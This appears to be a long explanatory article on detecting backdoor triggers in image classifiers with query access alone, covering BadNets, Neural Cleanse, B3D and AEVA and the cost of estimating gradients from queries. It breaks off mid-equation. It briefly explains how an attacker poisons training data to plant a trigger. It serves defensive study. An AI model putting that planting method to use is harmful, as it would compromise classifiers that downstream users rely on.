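# Searching for backdoor triggers in image classifiers with queries alone

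## What is a backdoor trigger, and what does someone who can only query the model see?

An attacker who plants a backdoor in an image classifier makes it assign a chosen label, called the target label, to images that contain a certain pattern, called the trigger. The classifier is a neural network that takes an image and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list, and its prediction is the class with the highest probability. On images without the trigger, a backdoored classifier predicts about as well as one without a backdoor, so ordinary testing tends to miss the backdoor.

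A traffic sign classifier might label stop signs, yield signs and no-entry signs correctly in clean photographs, but label them all as speed limit signs when a small white square appears in the bottom right corner of the picture.

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, showed that an attacker can produce such a model with little effort. They considered customers who pay an outside company to train a network, or who download a ready-made one. The attacker stamps the trigger on a random share of the training images, changes their labels to the target label and trains the network on these images together with the rest. Gu and colleagues did this to a detector for American road signs, using a yellow square, a picture of a bomb or one of a flower, each roughly the size of a Post-it note. The three models labelled between 90.3% and 94.2% of triggered stop signs as speed limits. Their average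 accuracy on clean images was 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2%, against 90.0% for a detector trained without a backdoor. The researchers also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and the model classified a photograph of it as a speed limit with 95% confidence.

A customer who checks accuracy on held-out images will probably accept a model like this, because none of those images carries the trigger. The bomb model's three-point loss of accuracy might make a careful customer suspicious, but the accuracy of the other two models would not.

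### The trigger equation and the attack success rate

The usual way to write a patch trigger is as a mixture of two images:

x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·p

Here x is the clean image and x′ the triggered one. The pattern p is an image of the same size as x, and the mask m holds a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel position. The original pixel stays where m is 0, and the pattern replaces it where m is 1. A value of 0.2 gives a blend of one fifth pattern and four fifths original. For the white square on an image of 32 by 32 pixels, m might be 1 on a block of 4 by 4 pixels in the corner and 0 everywhere else, with p white on that block. The mask's values then add up to 16. This sum, the L1 norm of the mask, is the standard measure of a patch trigger's size. A trigger that warps the whole image needs a different formula, because it moves pixels instead of covering them.

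The attack success rate (ASR) measures how well a trigger works. Apply the trigger to every image in a test set, and count how many get the label that the attacker wanted:

ASR = (triggered images that receive the target label) / (all triggered images)

Researchers differ on which images to count when measuring attack success rate (ASR). *DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) includes images that already belong to the target class, while *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) excludes them. With ten equally common classes and a perfectly accurate clean model, a trigger that changes nothing scores 10% if those images are included and 0% if they are excluded. The difference almost vanishes for planted triggers, which score near the top of the scale. Popovic and colleagues note that most attacks require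 an ASR above 95%.

An attacker can assign target labels in three ways. In an all-to-one attack, the trigger sends images of every class to a single label, as in the example of the white square. In an all-to-all attack, each class has its own target label, so stop signs might become yield signs and yield signs become no-entry signs. In a one-to-one attack, the trigger sends images of one victim class to one target class and is supposed to have no effect on other classes. The road-sign results above came from a one-to-one attack, stop sign to speed limit. In a separate experiment on handwritten digits, Gu and colleagues built an all-to-all backdoor that turned each digit into the next, and the network gave more than 99% of triggered images the intended wrong label.

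The arrangement matters a good deal to an inspector. Suppose a classifier has 43 equally common sign classes and a perfect all-to-all backdoor. An inspector who applies the planted trigger to a mixed batch of signs and counts how many are classified as "speed limit" will get one in 43, or 2.3%, and will discard the trigger as useless. To recognize the trigger, she has to sort her clean images by class and test each class separately. A full check covers 43 × 42 = 1,806 source-target pairs instead of 43 target labels.

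### Neural Cleanse: recovering the trigger with gradients

Trigger inversion means reconstructing a pattern that activates a model's backdoor, using the model and some clean images. Most later work builds on the method in *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019), which turned the search into an optimisation problem. Making a clean model classify every sign as a stop sign requires covering a large part of each image, because the change must outweigh the features of every other kind of sign. In a backdoored model, 16 white pixels are enough to make it classify any sign as a speed limit. The smallest change that forces the target label is therefore at most as large as the trigger, while the smallest change that forces any other label should be much larger.

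For each class c in turn, Neural Cleanse looks for the mask and pattern that minimise

loss(c, f(x′)) + λ·|m|

over a set of clean images. The loss is small when the model f assigns a high probability to class c for the triggered image x′. The term |m| is the L1 norm of the mask, and the weight λ sets how heavily size counts against a candidate. Wang and colleagues let the mask take values between 0 and 1, so that it can change smoothly, and they adjust λ during the run so that more than 99% of the clean images end up in class c. A standard gradient-based optimiser does the minimising. At every step it needs the gradient, that is, the rate at which the objective changes with each value in the mask and pattern, and computing that gradient requires the model's weights.

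The result is one mask per class. What remains is to decide whether any mask is suspiciously small, and for this Wang and colleagues use the median absolute deviation (MAD), a measure of spread that a few extreme values barely affect. Take seven classes with these invented mask sizes:

| Class | Mask size | Distance from median |
|---|---|---|
| Speed limit | 15 | 76 |
| Priority road | 79 | 12 |
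| Stop | 88 | 3 |
| Roadworks | 91 | 0 |
| Yield | 95 | 4 |
| No entry | 102 | 11 |
| Pedestrians | 110 | 19 |

The median size is 91, and the MAD, which is the median of the distances in the last column, is 11. Multiplying the MAD by 1.4826 puts it on the same scale as a standard deviation when the data follow a normal distribution, and gives 16.3. The anomaly index of a class is its distance divided by this number, which gives 76 / 16.3 = 4.7 for "speed limit" and 19 / 16.3 = 1.2 for "pedestrians". Wang and colleagues flag a class when its index exceeds 2 and its mask is smaller than the median, so "speed limit" is the only class flagged. With an ordinary standard deviation, the same mask would be only 2.3 standard deviations from the mean, because the outlier inflates the spread.

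The test relies on most classes being clean. If the masks for "stop" and "yield" shrank to 14 and 16, as if the attacker had planted three backdoors, the median would fall to 79, the scaled MAD would rise to 46, and the index for "speed limit" would drop to 1.4. The test would then flag no class, although three of the seven masks would be tiny.

Wang and colleagues ran one of their experiments on a German benchmark with 43 kinds of traffic sign and images of 32 by 32 pixels. Their trigger, a white square of 4 by 4 pixels, reached an ASR of 97.4% and lowered clean accuracy only from 96.83% to 96.51%. The mask that Neural Cleanse recovered had a size of 14.71, compared with 16 for the original trigger, and was in the same corner. The highest index was above 3 for each of six backdoored models, which covered digits, signs and faces, and below 2 for their clean counterparts. The two groups were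 clearly separated, but the number of models was small and most of the backdoored ones had a small white square as their trigger.

The recovered pattern need not resemble the planted one. Two of the face-recognition models were backdoored with a different attack, in which the attacker designs the trigger to strongly activate chosen neurons inside the network. For one of these models, the planted trigger had a size of 3,481, while Neural Cleanse recovered a trigger with a mask of size 311 in another part of the image, and it still activated the backdoor. A recovered trigger is therefore evidence that a backdoor exists and of which label it targets, but it may not be the attacker's pattern.

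Wang and colleagues also reported where the method fails. On the traffic signs, the mask for a planted square larger than 14 by 14 pixels no longer stood out from the rest, and the outlier test worked less well once more than 8 of the 43 classes had backdoors, much as in the invented example. In a face-recognition model with 1,283 classes, the test flagged the right label along with 23 labels that had no backdoor. One-to-one backdoors required a separate run for each pair of source and target class, which multiplies the computation by the number of classes. Wang and colleagues tried this on one pair of digits, and it worked. In the comparison that Popovic and colleagues compiled, mostly from an earlier study's figures, Neural Cleanse detected every traffic-sign model with an all-to-one patch but only 21% of those with a one-to-one patch.

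Even so, the basic plan is still in use. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning*, a 2025 survey, reports that trigger inversion had early success on image classifiers but has serious difficulty with triggers composed of several parts. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) still reconstructs one candidate trigger per class and looks for an outlier. It applies this method to a model that matches images with text, and it still needs the weights.

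### What the inspector has to work with

Many buyers never receive the model's weights. In *Black-box Detection of Backdoor Attacks with Limited Information and Data*, Dong, Yang and colleagues (2021) give the example of hospitals, banks and governments that buy face recognition or medical image analysis as a service. The vendor treats the model as intellectual property and gives buyers only black-box access, which means they can submit images and receive predictions. A buyer who does have the weights may lack the expertise to inspect them and may hire an outside inspector, who also gets only black-box access, for privacy reasons.

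Popovic and colleagues spell out the position of such an inspector in four assumptions, and each of them excludes a family of defences:

- She must reach a verdict before the system goes into use. This excludes filters that examine incoming images at run time, such as the one in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) that perturbs each image and treats an unusually stable prediction as a sign of a trigger.
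- She has a small set of clean images and no training data, so she cannot comb the training set for stamped and relabelled examples.
- She has one copy of one model. Methods that learn the difference between clean and backdoored models from a large collection of both are out of reach, and she lacks the means to train such a collection herself.
- She can run the model on any image she likes but cannot open it, alter it or compute its gradients. That removes Neural Cleanse.

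The size of the "small set" varies by method. Popovic and colleagues test each candidate trigger on 32 clean images, while *AEVA* (Guo, Li and Liu, 2021) assumes 40 per class, or 1,720 for the 43 classes of traffic sign. In the scenario of Popovic and colleagues, the attacker ships these images with the model, so a cautious inspector would presumably prefer to take her own photographs.

Interfaces also differ in how much they return. Probability feedback gives a probability for every class, while label feedback gives only the name of the most probable class. Suppose the inspector places a white square on an image of a stop sign, slightly off the planted position, and the model gives a probability of 0.90 for "stop" and 0.06 for "speed limit". She moves the square one pixel towards the corner, and the probabilities change to 0.84 and 0.12. With probability feedback, she can tell that she moved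 it in the right direction. With label feedback, both queries return "stop", so she learns almost nothing. Guo, Li and Liu, who work with labels alone, explain that estimating a useful direction from labels requires triggered images already close to the boundary of the target class, which an inspector without a working trigger cannot easily get. Dong and colleagues assume probability feedback, as do Popovic and colleagues for their search by simulated annealing.

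Some interfaces return more than either. In *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026), the inspector cannot see the object detector's weights but receives its raw predictions, before the step that discards overlapping boxes. A commercial service would not normally return these, so results that use them do not apply to an inspector who gets only final answers.

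Search effort is measured in queries, where one query means sending one image through the model and reading its output. Testing one candidate trigger on 32 clean images takes 32 queries. If the inspector knew that the trigger was a white square of 4 by 4 pixels, she could try all 841 positions in a 32-by-32 image with 26,912 queries. That is a manageable number, and for an all-to-one attack, seeing only the predicted labels would be enough. If each of the 16 pixels could be either black or white, there would be about 55 million candidates, and testing them all would take some 1.8 billion queries. Real patterns also have colours, unknown sizes and unknown shapes, which makes it infeasible to try every candidate, so the inspector needs a way to choose the next one based on the outputs she has already read.

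## Why is ordinary gradient descent unavailable?

Neural Cleanse uses gradient descent. At each step, it shifts every value in the mask and the pattern slightly in the direction that lowers the objective. An inspector who can only query the model cannot compute the gradient exactly. She can estimate it, but the estimates require queries and are useful only if small changes in the trigger change the objective.

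### What backpropagation needs

Software normally computes a neural network's gradient by backpropagation, which works back from the output through the layers, multiplying their rates of change. For example, a toy network with one input x might have a first layer that computes h = 2x and a second that returns 5h if h is positive and 0 otherwise. For x = 0.3, h is 0.6 and the output is 3. Backpropagation multiplies the two rates, 5 and 2, and gets 10, so a tiny increase in x raises the output by ten times as much. The calculation requires both weights and the value of h, because the second layer's rate would be 0 if h were negative.

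The procedure is the same for a real classifier, which may have millions of weights. One backward pass gives the rate for every value in the image and takes about as long as a few forward passes, however large the image is.

A query interface doesn't provide the model's weights or intermediate values. Popovic and colleagues point out that a model may also arrive as an executable file, which the buyer can run on her own machine but cannot inspect.

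### Finite differences: one query for every value

In the toy network, the inspector sees only that an input of 0.3 gives an output of 3. She can also send 0.4, read 4, and divide the change in the output by the change in the input: (4 − 3) / 0.1 = 10. This method, called finite differences, requires no knowledge of the weights, and here it gives the same answer as backpropagation.

For an image, she has to repeat the measurement for each value separately:

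rate for value k ≈ (f(x + δ·eₖ) − f(x)) / δ

Here f is the number she wants to change, such as the loss for the target label, δ is a small step, and eₖ is 1 at value k and 0 everywhere else. She needs one query for the unchanged image and one for each changed value. A two-sided version compares a step up with a step down, which is more accurate on smooth functions but takes two queries per value. A colour image has three values per pixel, so the cost of one gradient for one image is:

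| Image size | Values | Queries, one-sided | Queries, two-sided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 | 3,072 | 3,073 | 6,144 |
| 224 × 224 | 150,528 | 150,529 | 301,056 |
| 299 × 299 | 268,203 | 268,204 | 536,406 |

*ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017), an early study of attacks on classifiers through queries, uses images of the largest of these sizes and reports that one query takes tens of milliseconds on a single graphics processor. At 20 milliseconds per query, measuring the two-sided gradient of one image would take three hours. The attack therefore measures one value, or a small batch of values, and changes them immediately, without waiting for the whole gradient. Even so, *Hybrid Batch Attacks* (2019) reports that an attack of this kind used more than two million queries on average on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs.

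Those attackers wanted to change the label of one image, but a trigger has to work on many, so the inspector must average the gradient over her clean images. With 32 images of 32 by 32 pixels, one step takes 32 × 3,073 = 98,336 queries. The mask requires no extra queries, because she knows the trigger equation and can calculate the effect of the mask and the pattern from the effect of each value in the triggered image. A 1,000-step search for each of 43 traffic sign classes would still take about 4.2 billion queries.

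She also has to choose the step size. *Prior Convictions* (Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry, 2018) notes that a smaller step makes the estimate more accurate in principle but less reliable in practice, because of noise and limited precision. Suppose a probability rises at a rate of 0.05 as a pixel goes from black (0) to white (1), and the interface rounds to three decimals. A step of 0.01 changes the true probability by 0.0005, so the rounded values differ by 0 or 0.001, and the estimated rate is 0 or 0.1. A step of 0.5 makes the rounding error negligible, but the rate may change over that distance.

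### Random directions: cheaper and noisier

The inspector can avoid measuring every value by changing all of them at once. She draws a random direction v, for instance by choosing +1 or −1 for each value, takes a small step μ along it, and computes

estimate = [(f(x + μ·v) − f(x)) / μ] · v

The bracketed term is the rate of change along v, and multiplying it by v gives an estimate of the whole gradient. This takes two queries per image, whatever the image's size.

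Take an image with only two values, and let f be the target label's score, which she wants to raise. Its true gradient is (3, 1), so the score rises three times as fast with the first value as with the second. There are four possible directions:

| Direction v | Rate along v | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| (+1, +1) | 4 | (4, 4) |
| (+1, −1) | 2 | (2, −2) |
| (−1, +1) | −2 | (2, −2) |
| (−1, −1) | −4 | (4, 4) |

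The four estimates average to (3, 1), the true gradient, but none of them is close to it, and half have the wrong sign for the second value. A small step along (2, −2) still raises the score, because the gain from the first value outweighs the loss from the second. In general, a sufficiently small step along the estimate raises the score unless the rate along v is zero, but most of the step is perpendicular to the gradient.

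The sideways part of the estimate grows with the number of values in the image. Suppose only one of the 3,072 values in a small image affects the score, at a rate of 1. Any random direction then gives the correct estimate for that value, but gives +1 or −1 for each of the other 3,071, whose true rates are all 0.

Ma and Huang (2025), in *On the Optimal Construction of Unbiased Gradient Estimators for Zeroth-Order Optimization*, derive the general formula. Variance here means the average squared length of the error. For an image with d values, and with the rate along v measured perfectly, it is

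variance = (d − 1) · ‖∇f‖²

where ‖∇f‖ is the length of the true gradient. In the example with two values, this gives 1 × (3² + 1²) = 10, and the squared error of each estimate in the table is indeed 10. Better measurement cannot remove this error, because it comes from looking along only one direction.

Drawing the directions differently cannot remove this variance either. Ma and Huang (2025), in *Revisiting Zeroth-Order Optimization*, prove that, as the step shrinks, random signs have the lowest variance of any distribution of directions that gives the right gradient on average. Directions drawn evenly from a sphere reach the same minimum, as do directions that change a single value picked at random. Directions drawn from a normal distribution, a popular choice, have slightly higher variance, with a factor of d + 1 instead of d − 1. With thousands of values the difference is negligible,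 which fits the observation in *A note on hyperparameters in black-box adversarial examples* (2018) that the choice between normal and random-sign directions hardly affected attack success.

Averaging over n independent directions reduces the variance by a factor of n, so the typical error is √((d − 1)/n) times the gradient's length. For 100 directions, that is 5.5 times the gradient's length on an image of 32 by 32 pixels and 39 times on one of 224 by 224. To reduce the error to the gradient's length, the inspector would need 3,071 directions on the smaller image. Including the query for the unchanged image, that makes 3,072 queries, one fewer than finite differences need for a nearly exact gradient.

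Estimating the gradient from random directions therefore saves queries only if a rough estimate is good enough. In *A Theoretical and Empirical Comparison of Gradient Approximations in Derivative-Free Optimization*, Berahas, Cao and colleagues (2019) show that methods that average over random directions meet the accuracy conditions for reliable descent only with some probability at each step.

A very rough gradient can be enough to fool a classifier on single images. Ilyas and colleagues gave a random 20% of the gradient's entries the correct sign and the others a random sign, so about 60% were correct. One step in the resulting direction made a classifier mislabel more than 60% of the images. But any wrong label counted as a success, and each image got its own perturbation. A trigger must send many different images to one particular label, which is harder, so this result doesn't show that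 such a rough gradient would suffice for trigger inversion. *You Only Query Once* (2021) addresses a problem closer to trigger inversion, finding one pattern that makes a classifier mislabel many images, with only two queries per image. It describes the gradient estimate from a single direction as error-prone and searches over a coarser grid of values than the full image.

Searching fewer values reduces the noise in the gradient estimate. *Towards Fast LLM Fine-tuning through Zeroth-Order Optimization with Projected Gradient-Aligned Perturbations* (2025) shows that the variance depends on the number of dimensions searched, even if the full space is much larger. The inspector does not know where the trigger is, but if she did, and knew that it was a patch of 4 by 4 pixels, she would have only 48 colour values to find. A hundred random directions would then give an error about 0.7 times as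 long as the gradient, instead of 5.5 times.

### Flat objectives

Even an exact gradient would not help an inspector maximise the attack success rate (ASR) directly, because ASR changes only when at least one predicted label does. On 32 clean images, it can take only 33 values, from 0/32 to 32/32. If moving the white square one pixel towards the corner doubles the target label's probability but another label is still more probable on every image, ASR stays at 0%. Finite differences with small steps would then use 98,336 queries and give a derivative of zero for every value.

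The attack success rate (ASR) is constant between the points where a label flips, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere, even when computed by backpropagation with access to the weights. Wang and colleagues avoid this problem in Neural Cleanse by minimising a smooth loss based on the classifier's probabilities. An inspector who can see those probabilities can do the same. Popovic and colleagues search with a smoothed version of ASR, called cASR, which they also calculate from the probabilities.

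When the model returns only labels, the inspector has no probabilities from which to calculate a smooth objective, and what she can measure is flat almost everywhere. Guo and colleagues therefore mix each clean image with one that the model already assigns to the target label, to create images close to the point where the label changes. They find the proportions by binary search, which halves the interval containing that point with each query, so ten queries narrow it to about a thousandth. Near that point, only some small random changes produce the target label, and averaging the changes, with the unsuccessful ones reversed, gives an estimate of the gradient. But the estimate is for that mixed image, and the inspector still has to use it to find evidence of a trigger that works on all images.

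The trigger can also be discrete. In the patches that Popovic and colleagues search for, each pixel of the mask is either on or off, so it can't be changed by a small amount and has no derivative. Neural Cleanse lets the mask take values in between, and an inspector can do the same with queries by sending images in which the pattern is partly transparent. She must eventually round each value to 0 or 1 and check that the trigger still works. Other properties are harder to make continuous, such as the position of a patch, which she would normally move by whole pixels. For these she can compare neighbouring candidates and keep the better one, without calculating a gradient.

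### Too many triggers to try them all

Testing every possible trigger requires no gradients, but it is practical only for small families of triggers. A black-and-white patch of 3 by 3 pixels has 30 × 30 = 900 possible positions in a 32-by-32 image and 2⁹ = 512 possible patterns. That makes 460,800 candidates, or 14.7 million queries if each is tested on 32 images. Patches of 4 by 4 pixels would take 1.8 billion queries, which is too many to be practical.

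She can use far fewer queries by testing each candidate on one image first and dropping it if the label does not change. For an all-to-one trigger with an ASR of 95%, this test has only about a 5% chance of discarding the right candidate, provided the image does not already belong to the target class. The search then takes little more than 460,800 queries, which at 10 milliseconds each is less than an hour and a half.

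Popovic and colleagues rule out brute force because there are too many possible colour triggers to test. Nine pixels have 27 colour values, each with 256 levels, so there are 256²⁷, or about 10⁶⁵, possible patterns at each position. Restricting each colour value to fully on or fully off leaves eight colours per pixel and about 134 million patterns, or 121 billion candidates over the 900 positions. If the shape is also unknown, any subset of the 1,024 pixels could be the mask, which gives about 10³⁰⁸ masks.

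These numbers somewhat overstate the difficulty, because the inspector does not have to match the planted pattern exactly. If a black-and-white patch of 3 by 3 pixels still activates the backdoor with one wrong pixel, ten patterns work at the right position instead of one, and a random search needs about 46,000 attempts on average instead of 460,800. If patterns with two or three wrong pixels also raise the target label's probability a little, she can use these increases to move towards the trigger step by step. Without them, she would have to guess each new candidate.

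Popovic and colleagues write both that gradient-based optimisation is not feasible without access to the weights and that they cannot calculate gradients efficiently. Only the second statement is accurate, since two of the detectors in their comparison, those of Dong and colleagues and of Guo and colleagues, use gradients estimated from queries. With probability feedback and 32 small images, averaging 100 random directions takes 101 × 32 = 3,232 queries per step. This is about a thirtieth of the number needed for finite differences, but the inspector has to work with an estimate that is mostly noise.

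## Can a gradient be estimated from queries well enough to recover a trigger?

Gradients estimated from queries can recover small patch triggers if the model returns probabilities. B3D (black-box backdoor detection), by Dong and colleagues, minimises the same objective as Neural Cleanse but estimates every gradient from queries. On 572 models, it separated backdoored from clean ones about as accurately as Neural Cleanse did with access to the weights. Guo and colleagues addressed the harder case in which the model returns only labels. Their detector, AEVA (adversarial extreme value analysis), also estimates gradients, but it looks for signs of a backdoor without reconstructing the trigger.

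### B3D: searching over distributions of triggers

Neural Cleanse lets mask pixels be partly on, but B3D keeps each one on or off and adjusts the probability that it is on. It generates a mask by drawing each pixel from its own Bernoulli distribution, which is like tossing a biased coin. It generates a pattern by drawing each colour value from a normal distribution around the current best guess and squeezing the result into the range from 0 to 1. If the search succeeds, the probabilities end up close to 1 on a small group of pixels and close to 0 everywhere else.

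The average loss over all possible masks changes smoothly with the pixel probabilities, even though a single mask cannot change smoothly. The average therefore has a gradient, which the inspector can estimate. For example, if the loss is 0.5 when a certain pixel is on and 3.2 when it is off, raising that pixel's probability of being on from 50% to 60% lowers the average loss from 1.85 to 1.58.

The idea comes from natural evolution strategies, a family of methods that improve a distribution of candidates instead of a single candidate. *Natural Evolution Strategies* (2011) derives the gradient as follows. Let π(m) be the probability of drawing the mask m, and F(m) its loss. The average loss is

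J = Σ π(m)·F(m)

The gradient of π(m) equals π(m) times the gradient of its logarithm, so

∇J = Σ F(m)·∇π(m) = Σ π(m)·F(m)·∇log π(m)

The last expression is also an average over masks drawn from π, so the inspector can estimate it by drawing k masks, querying the model to measure the loss of each, multiplying each loss by ∇log π(m) and averaging the results. This requires the derivatives of π, which she chose, but not those of F.

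For coin tosses, the formula is short. A probability has to stay between 0 and 1, so B3D adjusts an unrestricted number θ for each pixel and converts it into the probability g = (tanh θ + 1)/2, which is 0.5 when θ is 0. Differentiating gives ∇log π(m) = 2(m − g), where m is 1 if the pixel is on and 0 if it is off. For a single pixel, the average of F·2(m − g) is

g·F(on)·2(1 − g) + (1 − g)·F(off)·2(0 − g) = 2g(1 − g)·(F(on) − F(off))

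This is the slope of the average loss with respect to θ, as it should be.

### One update on three pixels

Take an invented image with three pixels and a model whose trigger is a white third pixel. The pattern is already white, and only the mask is unknown. The classification loss is 0.1 if the third pixel is on and 3.0 if it is off, and each pixel that is on adds 0.2 for size. All three values of θ start at 0, so each pixel is on with probability 0.5. The inspector draws four masks:

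| Mask | Loss | 2(m − g) | Loss × 2(m − g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 1) | 0.5 | (+1, −1, +1) | (0.5, −0.5, 0.5) |
| (0, 1, 0) | 3.2 | (−1, +1, −1) | (−3.2, 3.2, −3.2) |
| (1, 1, 0) | 3.4 | (+1, +1, −1) | (3.4, 3.4, −3.4) |
| (0, 0, 1) | 0.3 | (−1, −1, +1) | (−0.3, −0.3, 0.3) |

The last column averages to (0.1, 1.45, −1.45). The true gradient, calculated from all eight possible masks, is (0.1, 0.1, −1.35). The estimate for the second pixel is far too large because, in these four masks, the second pixel was on exactly when the third was off. The calculation therefore attributes the missing trigger to both pixels. More masks would separate their effects.

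The estimated gradient still has the right signs. Moving each θ against it with a step size of 0.5 gives (−0.05, −0.73, 0.73), and the probabilities become 0.48, 0.19 and 0.81. Most masks in the next round will include the third pixel. Dong and colleagues take smaller steps. They use Adam, the same optimiser as Neural Cleanse, which rescales the gradient separately for each value. With their learning rate of 0.05, Adam's first step would raise the third pixel's probability only from 0.5 to 0.525.

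For the pattern, B3D uses the random-direction estimate again. It adds normally distributed noise ε, scaled by σ = 0.1, to all the pattern's values at once and averages F·ε/σ over a separate set of draws. Dong and colleagues simplify both calculations by varying the mask and the pattern separately, whereas the exact formula would vary them together. They hold the pattern at its current centre while testing masks, and they use the probabilities g as a partly transparent mask while testing patterns.

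B3D's published algorithm, unlike the random-direction formula, does not subtract the loss at the current pattern, which makes its estimate noisier. Suppose the loss were 3 for every pattern, making the true gradient zero. With 50 draws, the estimate for each value would still typically be off by 3 / (0.1 × √50) = 4.2. Subtracting the average loss of the 50 draws would remove this error without extra queries. The error also shrinks when the search goes well, because the loss then falls towards zero.

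B3D also omits the correction that gives natural evolution strategies their name. As *Integer Natural Evolution Strategies* (2026) explains, these methods multiply the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the distribution responds to each of its parameters. For a pixel that is on with probability g, the entry in this matrix is 4g(1 − g). The correction would leave the gradient unchanged at g = 0.5 but multiply it by 25 at 0.99 and by 250 at 0.999. Dong and colleagues expected the correction to make the updates unstable, since the probabilities approach 0 or 1 as the search converges.

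### How many queries B3D takes

In each iteration, B3D draws 50 masks and 50 patterns and measures the loss of each on a minibatch, a small random selection of the clean images. One iteration therefore takes 100 queries per image in the minibatch. Dong and colleagues run the search until it converges but report neither the number of iterations nor the size of the minibatch, so the total number of queries they used is unknown.

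With 32 images per minibatch, an iteration would take 3,200 queries. A search of 1,000 iterations per class would take 32 million queries for ten classes and 138 million for 43. At 10 milliseconds per query, that is almost four days for ten classes and about 16 days for 43. An inspector who runs the model on her own machine can process many images at once and finish much sooner, while one who pays per query would probably give up. An inspector could use fewer queries by drawing fewer samples, since Dong and colleagues got similar results with anywhere from 20 to 100 samples.

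In the tests described below, B3D drew its minibatches from 10,000 clean test images on one benchmark, 12,630 on another and 500 on the third. An inspector with only 32 clean images might not do as well, because a pattern that works on those 32 may fail on others.

### How well B3D did

Dong and colleagues tested B3D on three image datasets: CIFAR-10, which has small photographs in ten classes; the German traffic signs, in 43 classes; and ten classes from ImageNet at 224 by 224 pixels. All the models were ResNet-18s. The planted patches were 1, 2 or 3 pixels across on the small images and 15 pixels across on ImageNet. The table gives the share of models that each method classified correctly as clean or backdoored. The numbers of models come from the slides that accompany the paper.

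| | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs | ImageNet, ten classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean models | 50 | 43 | 50 |
| Backdoored models | 150 | 129 | 150 |
| Neural Cleanse | 95.0% | 100% | 96.0% |
| B3D | 97.5% | 100% | 96.0% |
| B3D without clean images | 97.5% | 100% | 95.5% |

On CIFAR-10, B3D classified five more of the 200 models correctly than Neural Cleanse did, entirely because it raised fewer false alarms. It flagged two of the 50 clean models, while Neural Cleanse flagged eight, but it missed three backdoored models and Neural Cleanse missed two. On ImageNet, each method made eight errors. B3D missed eight backdoored models, while Neural Cleanse missed six and raised two false alarms.

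Dong and colleagues trace the false alarms on CIFAR-10 to the partly transparent masks that Neural Cleanse allows. In one clean model, Neural Cleanse found a faint mask that covered a large area but had a size of only 20.5, against a median of 35.6 over the ten classes, and the outlier test flagged it. B3D's masks have pixels that are mostly on or off, and its smallest mask for the same model had a size of 31.6, against a median of 42.2. So B3D's greater accuracy here came from its masks, not from estimating the gradient. An inspector with access to the weights could use the same kind of mask and get the gradients with much less computation.

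Dong and colleagues found that the MAD test performed poorly in some cases, especially with few classes, so they also flagged any mask smaller than a quarter of the median. This extra rule helped both methods somewhat.

Although B3D had a perfect score on traffic signs, it flagged at least one other class along with the true target label on 58 of the 129 backdoored models. Neural Cleanse did so on 49. Most of these cases involved one-pixel triggers. Dong and colleagues examined one CIFAR-10 model with two flagged classes and concluded that it had two backdoors, although they had planted only one. They suspect that poisoning the training data can affect classes other than the target. An inspector who only has to accept or reject the model can ignore the extra labels, but they matter to anyone trying to identify the attacker's target class.

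The recovered triggers worked nearly as well as the planted ones. For 3-by-3-pixel patches on CIFAR-10, the triggers B3D recovered had an average mask size of 3.5, compared with 9 for the planted triggers, and an average attack success rate (ASR) of 98.9%. Many differed from the originals in position and colour. To find out why, Dong and colleagues took five models with one-pixel triggers and moved each trigger to every position in the image. Many positions gave a high ASR, so a search can find a working trigger without finding the original.

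In *What Response Marginals Miss*, Hwang and Seok (2026) define "functional recovery", in which the inspector succeeds by finding any trigger whose attack success rate (ASR) reaches a chosen threshold, whether or not the attacker planted it. B3D usually succeeded by that standard.

Dong and colleagues also checked whether recovered triggers help detect images that carry the planted trigger. They stamped the recovered trigger on an image and compared the model's probabilities before and after. The probabilities change completely on a clean image but barely change on one that already carries a trigger. By this measure, a random triggered image looked more suspicious than a random clean one 99.6% of the time on CIFAR-10, 99.5% on traffic signs and 98.1% on ImageNet. The triggers from Neural Cleanse gave results within 0.2 percentage points of these.

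In further tests on CIFAR-10, B3D and Neural Cleanse each detected all 50 models with a patch blended in at 20% strength, and 47 of 50 in which the attacker had left the labels of the poisoned images unchanged. On 200 models with a different architecture, VGG-16, B3D was correct for 97.0% and Neural Cleanse for 98.5%. These percentages count a backdoored model as detected even if the method named only wrong classes, as B3D did four times. In a model with two triggers for the same target label, B3D recovered only one, which is enough to reject the model.

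The evidence is therefore strong for one kind of backdoor, a small patch that makes the classifier give the same label to every image that contains it. On the small images, the planted patches covered at most nine pixels.

### Doing without clean images

Dong and colleagues also built a variant, B3D-SS, for inspectors who have no clean images. It makes 100 synthetic images per class by starting from random noise and changing each image until the model assigns it to that class, again using gradients estimated from queries. It then runs B3D on these images.

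The synthetic images have to be balanced across the classes the model predicts. If the model put most of them into the class "yield", a tiny trigger could move the rest there too, and "yield" would look like a target label even in a clean model.

Making the images also takes queries. With 50 draws per update, updating each of 1,000 images once takes 50,000 queries, and one update is rarely enough. On ImageNet, where images are much larger, random noise worked poorly, so Dong and colleagues used 1,000 pictures from the image generator BigGAN. The variant's 95.5% on ImageNet therefore depends on having a generator that produces suitable pictures, and someone inspecting a classifier of medical scans, for example, may not find one.

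In *DeepInspect*, an earlier detector, Chen, Fu and colleagues also make their own images. They first reconstruct substitute training images from the model. They then train a second network, the generator, to produce a trigger for any class they name, and look for a class whose trigger is unusually small. They argue that the method is black-box because it needs only the model's confidence scores, not its internals.

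But both steps rely on gradient descent. To improve the generator, Chen and colleagues need to know how the model's output changes with each pixel of the trigger, and they can compute this by backpropagation only if it passes through the model. Dong and colleagues and Guo and colleagues both point out that DeepInspect therefore needs access to the model's gradients or parameters. The inspector could estimate these gradients from queries instead, but she would then have to deal with the large number of queries and the noise described above, and the results that Chen and colleagues report would no longer apply. Hwang and Seok still list DeepInspect among the black-box methods.

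### AEVA: looking for a peak with labels alone

When the model returns only a label, the inspector cannot measure the loss that B3D minimises. Guo and colleagues instead search for an adversarial perturbation, a small change to an image that makes the model return a chosen label. Others had already shown how to find one using only labels.

To connect the two problems, they rewrite the trigger equation:

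(1 − m)·x + m·p = x + m·p − m·x

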